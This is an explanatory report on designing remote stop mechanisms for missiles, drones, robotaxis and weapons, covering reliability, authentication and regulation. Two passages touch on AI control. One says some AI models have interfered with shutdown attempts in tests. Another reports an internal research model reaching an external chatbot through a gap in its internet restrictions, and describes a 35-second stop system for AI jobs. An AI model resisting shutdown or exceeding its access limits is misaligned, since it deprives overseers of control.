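An attacker without the key can still guess the tag. If the machine checks ten attempts a second, the attacker can make about 315 million guesses in a year. A tag of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so the chance of success over that year is roughly 315 million divided by 2ᵇ.

| Tag length | Possible values | Chance of a correct guess within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | Certain, within two hours |
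| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | About 7 per cent |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | About 1 in 3,500 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 2 in 100 billion |

A 7 per cent chance is much too high for a fleet, though it might be tolerable for one lawnmower. If an attacker could send ten guesses a second to each of 1,000 cars, every one with its own key, about 73 of the cars would accept a forged command within a year. With 64-bit tags, the chance that even one car would accept one is about 1 in 60 million.

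By this measure the 40 bits in the flight termination proposal look short, but an attacker can keep guessing only while the flight lasts. At 40 guesses a second during a 24-hour flight, the chance of a match is about 1 in 320,000. Even if a guess matched, the command field would contain random bits, which would probably not form a termination command. A car that stays connected for ten years needs a longer tag.

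Using a short tag and blocking further attempts after several wrong ones, as some designers may prefer, is a mistake for a stop command. An attacker could send junk until the machine no longer accepted anything, and the next genuine stop would fail. A longer tag adds very little delay. At the 2,800 bits a second used in the study's simulations, another 32 bits take 11 milliseconds to send.

### Getting the genuine command through

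Encryption makes transmission errors more damaging. If a single bit changes in transit, about half the decrypted bits are wrong, and the receiver discards the message. At an error rate of one bit in 100, only 53 per cent of 64-bit messages arrive intact.

Error correction adds extra bits that help the receiver work out what was sent. A simple code with seven extra bits can repair any single error, which raises the share of usable messages to 84 per cent. Repetition helps even more. At 40 messages a second, sending the command ten times takes a quarter of a second. If errors strike at random, the chance of losing all ten messages is about 1 in 1,700 without the code and 1 in 100 million with it.

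Real interference is less random than that. For the Range Commanders Council's study, Brigham Young University simulated bursts from radars and from a military radio network that used the same frequencies. With the radio network, far too many messages failed when the command signal was weak, but none failed once the energy in each bit was about 1.6 times that of the interference. Error correction cannot protect the link from a jammer with enough power.

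The vehicle carries two receivers, and either one can end the flight. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in 10,000. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that affects both receivers, such as a fire in the compartment they share, those shared causes alone would disable both on five flights in 10,000. The 2025 standard therefore calls for separate power, cables and connectors, and for placing the receivers as far apart as possible, for instance on opposite sides of the vehicle. The drawback of a second receiver is that a fault in either one may end a healthy flight.

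The fail-safe logic triggers less readily than the command path. In Tow's diagram, it monitors the power and signal at both receivers and acts only if both receivers fail, so a flight does not end because the wing shades one antenna during a turn. For drones with a separate control link, the standard also permits a fail-safe that acts only when both the control link and the termination link are lost. The standard warns designers to look for faults that would hide the loss of the control link, since the fail-safe would then never act.

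### Keeping the stop separate from the computer

People are most likely to need a remote stop when the computer that steers the machine has crashed, is running faulty code or is under an intruder's control. A stop command that depends on that computer to carry it out will fail in those cases.

The Range Commanders Council's 2025 standard requires a flight termination system to operate independently of every other system on the vehicle. The termination system has its own main power source, and its receiver sends its output directly to the devices that arm the termination. On a remotely piloted aircraft, the ordinary control link may serve as a second way to end the flight, but it must not be able to override the independent system.

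On a robot like Athena, which has a separate stop receiver, the receiver itself should check the tag, and the main computer should be unable to restore power. A car is harder because it still needs steering, which normally depends on the driving computer. One compromise is for the receiver to start a timer when it signals the computer to pull over. If the car is still moving after, say, 30 seconds, a separate brake controller stops it where it is. This delays the stop if the computer has failed, but it gives a working computer time to steer the car out of the traffic lane.

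The separation has to include software, because a computer that can rewrite the receiver's program or replace its keys can disable the stop without changing the wiring. The standard prohibits hidden functions in termination software and requires an independent team to check the code before use and after any change. In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to keep the stop out of reach of the software it controls.

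### Autonomous flight termination

Rocket engineers have also removed the remote command. Excluding the time it takes to send a command, a safety officer has only about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide whether to destroy the rocket, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. A rocket moving at 2 km/s travels 5 km in that time, and a rushed officer may destroy one that is working properly.

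An autonomous flight termination unit determines on board whether to end a rocket's flight. It calculates the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation, inertial sensors or both, and checks whether the flight still satisfies rules that the range loaded before launch. A typical rule concerns where the wreckage would fall if the engines stopped at that moment. If the flight breaks a rule, the unit ends it. Mobility Engineering reported that every vehicle launching from a US federal range would need such a unit from 2025.

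Without a command link, nobody can forge, replay or jam a stop command. But someone still has to prepare the rules, and access to them becomes the credential to protect. An error in the rules could destroy a healthy rocket or let a dangerous one keep flying, and nobody could correct it after launch. The unit also needs accurate position data. Falsified satellite signals could make a rocket that is on course appear off course, or the reverse. Inertial sensors provide a check that an outsider cannot falsify by radio, although their errors grow with time. The 2025 standard also applies its survival requirements to the tracking equipment, and designers have to show what happens if a single bit changes in the mission data.

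The range also gives up human judgement during the flight. An officer can hold back when the tracking data looks wrong, or end a flight for a reason that nobody wrote into the rules. Giving that up is reasonable for a rocket, which flies for minutes over an area that the range has cleared, and whose danger depends mainly on where the pieces would land. It would be a poor tradeoff for a weapon, because the reason to stop it may have nothing to do with its position, such as when its owner has agreed to a ceasefire.

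### How many trials show that a stop works

The 2025 standard sets a reliability target of at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. To show this by trials alone, an operator needs 2,995 trials without a failure. That is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is no greater than 0.05, so a system with a reliability of 0.999 or less would achieve such a run at most 5 per cent of the time. If one trial fails, the operator needs about 4,740 trials in total.

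No range can destroy 2,995 missiles to test their termination systems. Tow counted about 80 operations with the enhanced system by March 2011, 40 on the ground and 40 in flight, all without a failure. By the same calculation, 80 successes show only that the system's reliability is at least about 96 per cent, and the 40 flights alone show at least about 93 per cent. The system may well be much more reliable, but proving that would take far more operations.

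The Range Commanders Council therefore treats the target as met if the system follows the standard's design rules, its components pass their tests and the whole system passes its checks before flight. Electronic components for a single flight must work through eight cycles of heat and cold, and the test units for a new design through 24 cycles over a wider temperature range. NASA ran its ground system from end to end for 48 hours and drove equipment around Edwards to test reception. These checks are good evidence against faulty parts and poor workmanship, but they cannot rule out a failure the designers never considered. In 1999 the Global Hawk's receiver picked up a correctly formed termination command and carried it out, which would have passed a test of this kind.

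An operator has to measure false stops separately from failures to stop. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft from the US aviation regulator, defines the reliability of a flight safety system as ending a flight when required and not ending one by mistake. Trials in which someone orders a stop can reveal only failures to stop. Measuring false stops depends on how long the system has run. After T hours without a false stop, an operator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/T an hour. To show a rate below one in 10,000 hours, a fleet needs 30,000 hours without a false stop, which 500 cars driving ten hours a day would reach in six days.

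The right reliability target depends on the harm a failed stop could do. For commercial rockets whose failure would cause between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties on average, the FAA draft sets a reliability target of 0.900 with 95 per cent confidence, which could be demonstrated with only 29 faultless trials. The FAA requires a highly reliable system when the expected harm is greater.

Cars and robots survive a stop, so they are easier to test than missiles. An operator could stop each of 300 cars ten times and have 3,000 trials. But if all the trials took place in a depot with good reception, they would be weak evidence that the stop command works in a tunnel or a crowded stadium. A software update may also introduce a new fault, so the operator should repeat at least some of the trials after each update.

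### Time from order to halt

A stop that comes too late has failed, so a reliability figure needs a time limit. Under the 2025 standard, 250 milliseconds from the start of the command to the termination action is acceptable for most ranges. At 400 miles an hour, a Global Hawk covers about 45 metres in that time. The standard also calls for ranges to allow for delays before the command, including those in the tracking data, the displays and the officer's reaction.

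In November 2026, OpenAI announced a much slower stop for AI models running in its data centres. Its Control Room can prevent further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job has an identification number. When the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. A stop order withdraws that permission. The delay comes from a cache, which stores permissions briefly because there are so many requests to check. If Control Room itself is unavailable, the system denies all requests, so a fault there causes a false stop across the whole research operation.

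OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because its researchers often change the code of their own jobs, and this way the stop doesn't depend on that code. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's own process may keep running after a stop, although it can't get more output from the model. Programs the model had already written and started could presumably continue too, so operators may also need a way to stop those processes or cut their network access.

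The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an internal research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reported that OpenAI's monitoring detected this and that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room would shorten only the part of such a delay that follows the decision to stop the job. Operators therefore need to practise making that decision and measure how long it takes, as well as timing the link.

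## Stopping a driverless car

On a public road, the person who decides that a driverless taxi must stop often doesn't work for the company that can stop it. Fortune (2026) listed several cases in which police had trouble with Waymo's cars. In December 2025, one drove into an active crime scene in Los Angeles and could not follow an officer's directions to leave. In February 2026, another drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta, and a month later a third blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting. The officers had no radio link to the cars.

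### Five routes to the car

| Who wants the stop | Route | What they can do | What the route depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Emergency button, screen or telephone | Ask for help, and get out once the car has stopped | Staff who answer |
| Remote assistant | The company's link to one car | Advise the car, or make it stop and stay stopped | A working link and a free assistant |
| Fleet control | The company's link to all its cars | Stop, recall or redirect the whole fleet | Working links and servers |
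| Police officer at the car | Voice device in the car, or its manual controls | Ask staff to stop or move the car, or drive it away | Staff who answer, or a car with a steering wheel |
| Official elsewhere | Telephone call or message to the company | Have the company clear an area | The company's response |

Only the company's staff hold credentials that the car accepts remotely. Anyone else who wants to stop the car has to persuade the staff to do it or go to the car in person.

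California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two kinds of remote staff. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, while a remote driver steers and brakes in real time. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. A remote driver needs an individual permit from the state. An assistant needs a driving licence and company training for each type of request, but no permit. The state is therefore stricter about who may drive a car remotely than about who may stop one, although stopping in a fast lane can also cause a crash.

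### California's deadlines

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted these rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Several implement section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which lawmakers passed in 2024 and took effect on 1 July 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) gives the text.

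The company must run a telephone line for emergency officials whenever one of its driverless cars is on a public road, and staff must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a voice device that connects a nearby official to a person just as fast. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

The 30 seconds cover only the wait for an answer. A car going 25 miles an hour travels about 335 metres in that time. The caller then has to identify the car and explain the problem, and neither the law nor the testing rules limit the time until the car stops.

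If a car has an override that lets someone on board drive it, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. This is the only route that does not go through the company's staff. But section 38751 does not require a car to have an override, so a car built without a steering wheel may lack one. The law exempts trucks of 10,001 pounds or more from the requirements for the voice device and override access, but not from the requirement for the telephone line.

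An official who wants to keep robotaxis away from a fire or a shooting can send the company an emergency geofencing message with a location and an initial duration, which the official can extend. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers a mile in two minutes, so it could reach the area from a mile away before the company has to send anything. Officials should therefore draw the area wider than the danger itself.

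The DMV's announcement describes a stricter rule, under which every car inside the area must leave and no other may enter. But the legal deadline is for the company to instruct its cars, not for the cars to leave. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department reworded its definition of the area after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. A company whose cars ignore the restriction may still face permit limits or a suspension.

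The rules also require companies that test without a driver to report immobilised cars every month. A car counts as immobilised if it stops in an active traffic lane and someone then has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report must give the time and place, how many minutes the car stood still, who moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. These figures should eventually show how often driverless cars get stuck and for how long, which the public now learns mostly from videos.

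The definition may not cover a car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's advice and then drives on by itself. Another item records whether several of the company's cars were blocking lanes within 50 metres of each other. That would reveal a cluster at one junction but not a hundred cars spread across a city, unless the DMV compared the times in the individual reports.

### Who may send a message, and who checks

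Section 38751 lets any "emergency response official" send a geofencing message. The term includes dispatchers, police officers and other first responders, but is not limited to them. An official who wants to start sending messages notifies the company, which has 30 business days to supply the information the official needs. Officials can send the message by any commonly available means of communication.

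Neither section 38751 nor the testing rules specify how the company should check that a message or a call comes from a real official. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their cars meet current industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". That addresses forged commands sent to the car, but an impostor who convinces the company's staff does not need to forge a command, because the staff will send a genuine one with a valid signature.

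Each company must publish a plan for first responders that includes the emergency number and instructions for cutting the car's electrical power and for using the override, if there is one. Publishing the plan is useful because a paramedic may see the car for the first time at a crash. But since anyone can find the number, knowing it doesn't prove that a caller is a first responder. A robber or a stalker could call and ask the company to stop a car with a particular passenger inside.

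Staff can verify an officer at the car more easily than a caller elsewhere. The voice device shows that the speaker is next to the car, and the cameras may show a uniform or a patrol car. To verify messages sent from elsewhere, the company could use the 30 business days to give each agency a login and record a callback number. A callback should fit within the two-minute limit if someone at the agency answers quickly.

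The larger the area a message covers, the more checking is worthwhile. If a message closes one block for an hour, the company should act first and check afterwards, because a hoax would cause little more than some detours. If it covers half a city, the company should wait for the callback before acting, because a false message would shut down much of the service. The law sets no maximum size or duration.

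As a side effect, the two-minute limit now requires every company to maintain a command that can redirect its whole fleet at short notice, and anyone who steals the right credential could misuse that command.

The state does not hold that credential. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation, and it can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, but someone at the company still has to bring the cars in.

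### The Wuhan outage

An order to the company achieves little if the company has lost contact with its cars. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of busy roads in Wuhan. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh reported in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so roughly one in ten stopped.

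Police reported no injuries. But *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some of the cars had stopped on the city's ring roads and that some drivers behind them could not avoid a collision. The doors opened, but some passengers did not want to step out into fast traffic. One spent almost two hours on an elevated road before being rescued by traffic police.

The emergency button connected some passengers to help but not others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger who saw an on-screen message promising staff within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, heard that the network had failed, and got out. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system hung up each time.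 That passenger needed more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service.

The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", and on 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. By 5 September neither Baidu nor the authorities had disclosed the cause, FintecDaily reported. In July 凤凰网 attributed the stops to a loss of communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that left each car where it was. This fits what the agent told the first passenger, but it does not explain why most of the fleet kept going.

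If that account is right, these were false stops caused by how the cars responded to losing contact. The cars could probably still steer, so pulling over first would have prevented much of the disruption.

The number of cars stuck at once points to a shared cause in any case. If each of 1,000 cars independently spent one minute in every thousand stuck in a lane, an average of one car would be stuck at any moment, and the chance of finding ten or more stuck at once would be about one in nine million. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, suggested that such fleet-wide failures may be harder for operators to deal with than isolated accidents. They certainly take longer to clear. If ten crews each needed 15 minutes to reach and move a car, clearing 100 cars would take two and a half hours.

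### How China's regulators responded

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Later in April the central government told local authorities to inspect their own road tests and stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Companies could not add robotaxis, start pilot projects or expand to more cities, though existing services elsewhere kept running. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) described the freeze as at least the second to result from an incident involving Baidu.

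Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In August passengers could again hail Apollo Go cars in some outer districts of Wuhan, where traffic is lighter. No cause has been published, so outsiders cannot judge whether Baidu has fixed the fault or only moved its cars to places where a repeat would do less harm.

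China has also adopted a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reported that a car must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and that the standard sets requirements for when and how the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. A Baidu subsidiary helped draft the standard. The draft submitted for approval in June addressed the suspected fault in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网, if the link becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must respond sensibly using its own equipment and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

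California's rules on the same problem focus on the company, requiring a backup communications network, constant monitoring of the link and a description of what the car can do if the link fails. They also set deadlines for the company's staff, whereas the Chinese draft sets a requirement for the car when staff cannot reach it. A city needs both kinds of rule, because staff who answer every call within 30 seconds still cannot move a car they have lost contact with, and a car may drive into a crime scene even if it handles a lost link perfectly.

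### The San Francisco blackout and the queue for help

A fault outside the company can also stop many robotaxis at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 robotaxis blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles, according to Fortune. An industry insider quoted in FintecDaily said the cars stopped because the dead signals had triggered their minimal risk strategy.

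A blackout of this kind can overwhelm remote staff even if every link works, because many cars need help at the same time. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 40 assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for an hour between requests, so about 13 assistants are busy at any moment and no car has to wait. During a blackout, a car might need help after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can handle only 40 requests a minute, so they can keep 200 cars driving (40 a minute times five minutes) while the other 600 stand still.

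| Situation | Assistants | Cars driving | Cars standing | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 40 | 787 | 13 | Almost none |
| Blackout | 40 | 200 | 600 | 14 minutes |
| Blackout | 80 | 400 | 400 | 4 minutes |
| Blackout | 134 | 667 | 133 | Almost none |

These figures are illustrative and ignore random bunching, which would lengthen the waits. Even so, a company staffed for three times its normal demand can still have three quarters of its fleet standing in the road. Making the cars need less help would be cheaper than hiring enough assistants for the worst evening of the year. If each car could get through enough dark junctions to drive for 20 minutes between requests, the original 40 assistants could just keep up.

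A company in this position could also clear the roads by using fleet control to pull cars over before they reach the affected junctions. A geofencing message would have the same aim, but an official would have to draw the area while the power cut was still spreading. Company staff can see where their cars are slowing down and should not need to wait for one.

The company should keep calls from police and firefighters out of the general queue. Otherwise it could meet the 30-second deadline all year but miss it during a blackout, when an ambulance may be stuck behind one of its cars. Regulators could test this with an unannounced drill in which dozens of officers call at once.

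### Should the police have their own key?

The police could avoid the company's queue if they held a credential that the cars accepted directly. An officer who saw a robotaxi heading towards a crowd could stop it without finding a phone number or explaining the situation. The stop would also work if the company's staff were overwhelmed or refused to cooperate. Police can already signal a human driver to pull over, and supporters can argue that removing the driver should not reduce that power.

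The police can have a car slowed remotely without holding the credentials themselves, as they did when OnStar slowed a stolen Tahoe in Visalia. The owner consented, the police chose the moment, and an OnStar advisor sent the command. To misuse the system, a dishonest officer would have had to deceive OnStar, and an advisor who followed the procedure would not have acted without a request.

This separation was procedural, since OnStar had the technical means to slow the car by itself. It is weaker for a robotaxi because the company usually both owns the car and holds the credential, so the owner's consent is not an independent check. The person inside is also normally a paying passenger rather than a thief, so a wrongful stop harms an innocent person.

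Giving police a key would add many more people who could stop a car, and a single stolen login might halt traffic. If one key worked for every manufacturer's cars, a flaw in the shared system would expose all the fleets together. An officer far from the car might also stop it on a level crossing, a mistake that a remote assistant watching the cameras could avoid. The power could also be misused for political ends. Fortune reported that people burned Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles, while activists claimed that the police had access to the cars' camera footage. A power to stop any robotaxi near a demonstration would deepen that distrust, even if the police never abused it.

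The mass stops in Wuhan and San Francisco are poor evidence for giving police a key to stop driverless cars remotely. The cars had already stopped, and the police needed a way to move them. If the Wuhan cars had lost their connection, a police command sent over the same connection would have failed too.

The case for local access is stronger, because an officer at the car can see what is around it, and anyone who stole the means of access could move only one car at a time, in person. California already lets police and firefighters use a car's manual controls if it has them. The state should extend this to cars without a steering wheel, for instance through a device that lets an officer move the car to the side of the road at walking pace.

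For remote orders, an automated request through the company would give the police most of the speed of a direct key. An agency would sign the request with its own credential, and the company's server would check it and pass on the command without waiting for staff. The company could limit each agency to its own district, record every request and revoke a stolen credential without changing anything in the cars. The server should run separately from the company's other systems so that the same outage doesn't disable both. If drills showed that companies often missed their deadlines even with such a system, the case for a direct police key would be much stronger.

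## Calling off an autonomous weapon

Police and robotaxi companies may disagree about who should hold the key, but both want a genuine stop order to work. An autonomous weapon also has an enemy who gains from interfering with the stop command. The enemy can jam the link so that the owner can't call the weapon off, or try to send its own stop command, which is cheaper than shooting the weapon down. Some weapons also crash or fail to explode behind enemy lines, so the enemy will eventually have a receiver to take apart.

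Sometimes the enemy wants the attack to go ahead. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Department of Defense how it was guarding against foreign actors manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. If a decoy draws a weapon towards a hospital, jamming keeps the owner from correcting the mistake.

Because an enemy can capture a weapon and extract its keys, weapons have even more reason than cars to use digital signatures instead of a shared fleet key, although the enemy can still learn from a captured receiver which frequencies to jam. The safe state is also harder to choose. A robotaxi can stay parked until its owner collects it, but if a weapon lands intact, the enemy can take its explosive and electronics. Blowing it up in the air prevents that but drops fragments on anyone below.

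### Aborting an attack by radio

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead. It circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. The operator of a Switchblade 300, an American model that a soldier launches from a tube, watches video from its camera and can call off the attack during the final approach.

The operator has very little time to call off an attack. Suppose a munition is diving at 45 m/s when a child walks up to the target. The picture reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, and the munition needs two seconds to pull away. In those four seconds it travels 180 metres. If the munition is closer than that when the child appears, the abort comes too late even if the link works perfectly.

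Jamming is also most effective at the end of the dive. If the munition is 10 km from the operator and 200 metres from an equally powerful jammer beside the target, it receives the jammer's signal 2,500 times as strongly as the operator's. A directional antenna and a signal spread over many frequencies can make up part of that difference. The munition sends its video to a receiver that is about as far from the jammer as from the munition, so the operator may still receive it. The operator could therefore watch the child arrive without being able to stop the attack.

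### Limits set before launch

A weapon that has lost its link can still end its own attack if its crew set limits before launch. An area limit bars attacks outside a box on the map, and a time limit bars attacks after a set time.

To stay within an area limit, the weapon needs an accurate position, even if an enemy is falsifying its satellite signals. Inertial sensors that drift by 2 km an hour could be a kilometre out after half an hour, so the crew should set the area's boundary at least a kilometre from anything the weapon must not hit. A time limit needs only a clock inside the weapon, which nobody can jam. It also limits how far the weapon can stray after a position error, since a munition flying at 30 m/s with 20 minutes left can't go further than 36 km. A battery with 20 minutes of charge would enforce the same limit even if the software failed.

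Neither limit helps if the situation changes after launch, but a shorter time limit makes such a change less likely. Suppose civilians enter the area at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that some arrive during a 30-minute search is 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a five-minute search. The shorter search is also more likely to end without finding a target.

### Mines that stop by themselves

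The most exact rules for weapons that stop themselves concern mines. The mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as amended in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At most 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

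Self-destruction blows the mine up, while self-deactivation leaves it on the ground without something it needs to work, typically a charged battery. If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could still be there after 30 days, and many of those could stay live for another three months. After 120 days, at most ten should still work, but a clearance team would have to treat all 1,000 as live.

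If the two mechanisms fail independently, the rule lets the back-up fail in at most one in 100 of the mines that did not blow up. This makes the rule easier to test, because at the 95 per cent confidence that the test ranges use, separate tests of the two mechanisms take 29 and 299 faultless trials, while testing both together takes 2,995. The mechanisms may share a battery, but that does less harm than a shared part in a flight termination system, because a battery that dies early deactivates the mine even though it may prevent self-destruction.

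Thirty days would be far too long for a weapon that moves around looking for targets, but the combination of two mechanisms still suits such a weapon. A loitering munition that finds no target could explode over empty ground, and if that failed, its fuse would lose power a few minutes later.

### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets US policy for weapons, other than mines, that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. Protection against tampering must be stronger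 for weapons that could do more harm if an outsider interfered with them.

None of these rules requires that a weapon can be stopped by radio. A weapon that ends its attack when its time limit expires satisfies the first, and the rule on deactivation does not require deactivation to work after launch. The directive's ethical principles go further, calling for the ability to deactivate "deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. But they set no deadline or reliability figure, whereas the US test ranges set both for ending the flight of a stray missile.

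The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment, if an operator supervises them and can stop them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Under the original version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version omits that rule. It still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only what an operator has selected, so much of the restriction survives, but designers no longer have an instruction for how the weapon should behave when communications fail.

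On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a further revision of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. In July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, so a newer text may since have replaced the 2023 wording.

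The memorandum also calls for military AI that people can monitor and correct, and that no adversary or company can disable. A remote stop serves the first aim but puts the second at risk, because an adversary could steal the stop command and use it to disable the weapon.

The ability to abort an attack becomes more important as people hand over the decision to start one to AI. In June, Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that a revised US targeting doctrine envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If humans only monitor, preventing a mistake means stopping an attack that has already begun, which requires somebody to be watching. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials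 on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

### Disabling captured weapons

An owner may also want to stop a weapon that someone else is using. In the summer of 2014, the Islamic State group captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. The group used captured weapons to take the Mosul Dam, and the United States began bombing equipment it had supplied. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, an essay for Scientific American, Zittrain (2014) argued that governments should consider building in a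 way to disable such weapons remotely, as owners can with stolen phones.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, proposed that any weapon with onboard electronics stop working on a set date unless a satellite had sent it a coded renewal. The renewals would go out routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon. In a post in Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, he suggested renewing tanks about every six months, with a code that the owning country signs digitally and that a crew could also enter by hand.

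For a stolen weapon, an authorization that expires unless renewed works better than a stop command. A thief can block a stop command by covering the antenna with metal, but blocking a renewal only lets the authorization expire. Expiry also limits the damage from a stolen key. An enemy could use the key to keep captured tanks running, but not to stop the owner's tanks, because the system has no stop command to forge.

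The drawback of credentials that expire is that a besieged unit unable to renew them loses the use of its tanks as soon as a thief would. Islamic State took Mosul on 10 June 2014 and the Mosul Dam on 7 August, 58 days later. If the tanks it captured had needed renewals, with dates spread evenly through the year, the number still working by then would have depended on the length of the renewal period.

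| Renewal period | Average time a tank keeps working without a new code | Share of tanks stopped after 58 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | All |
| 90 days | 45 days | 64 per cent |
| 180 days | 90 days | 32 per cent |
| 360 days | 180 days | 16 per cent |

With Zittrain's six-month period, about two thirds of the captured tanks could still have driven to the dam. A 30-day period would have stopped them all, but it would also have disabled the tanks of any garrison that held out for a month without a code. Entering codes by hand eases this problem because a besieged crew can receive the code in one short message by voice radio. But the officer who reads out the code has to be sure the caller is not a captor or a prisoner under duress.

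Soldiers have reason to distrust such a lock. As Zittrain acknowledges, tanks start without a key because crews too easily lose keys in battle. If each renewal wrongly locked one tank in 1,000, a force of 1,000 tanks would lose about two a year, which a commander could probably accept. A flaw that let an enemy lock all 1,000 on the day of an attack would be far worse, and years of trouble-free renewals could not prove that no such flaw existed. A bypass inside the tank would reassure the crew, but an enemy who captured the tank would look for it.

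Captors also have months to work on the hardware. A reader commenting on Schneier's security blog post *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) argued that somebody could replace the part that blocks the detonator. This objection is strong for shells and older tanks, whose essential parts are mechanical, but weaker for guided missiles, which are useless without their electronics. Zittrain mentions an analyst's suggestion that Stinger anti-aircraft missiles for Syrian rebels should work only inside the theatre of war, and missiles like these are better candidates for a lock than tanks.

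Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* asked how a signal would reach a battlefield without phone masts. Zittrain pointed to the links that control drones from thousands of miles away. An enemy can jam those links, but a renewal signal has to get through only once every several months.

Zittrain, a self-described sceptic of kill switches, also worried that governments would supply more weapons if locks made them seem safe. If captors then learned to defeat the locks, the world would be worse off than before. In the essay, he considers giving control to the recipient country, the supplier, or the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto a shutdown. The recipient is the least troublesome choice, because an army is more likely to trust a lock that its own government controls. Zittrain later said in Marketplace's *Should weapons have kill switch* (2015) that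 "kill switches" had probably been the wrong name.

### Destroying a nuclear missile in flight

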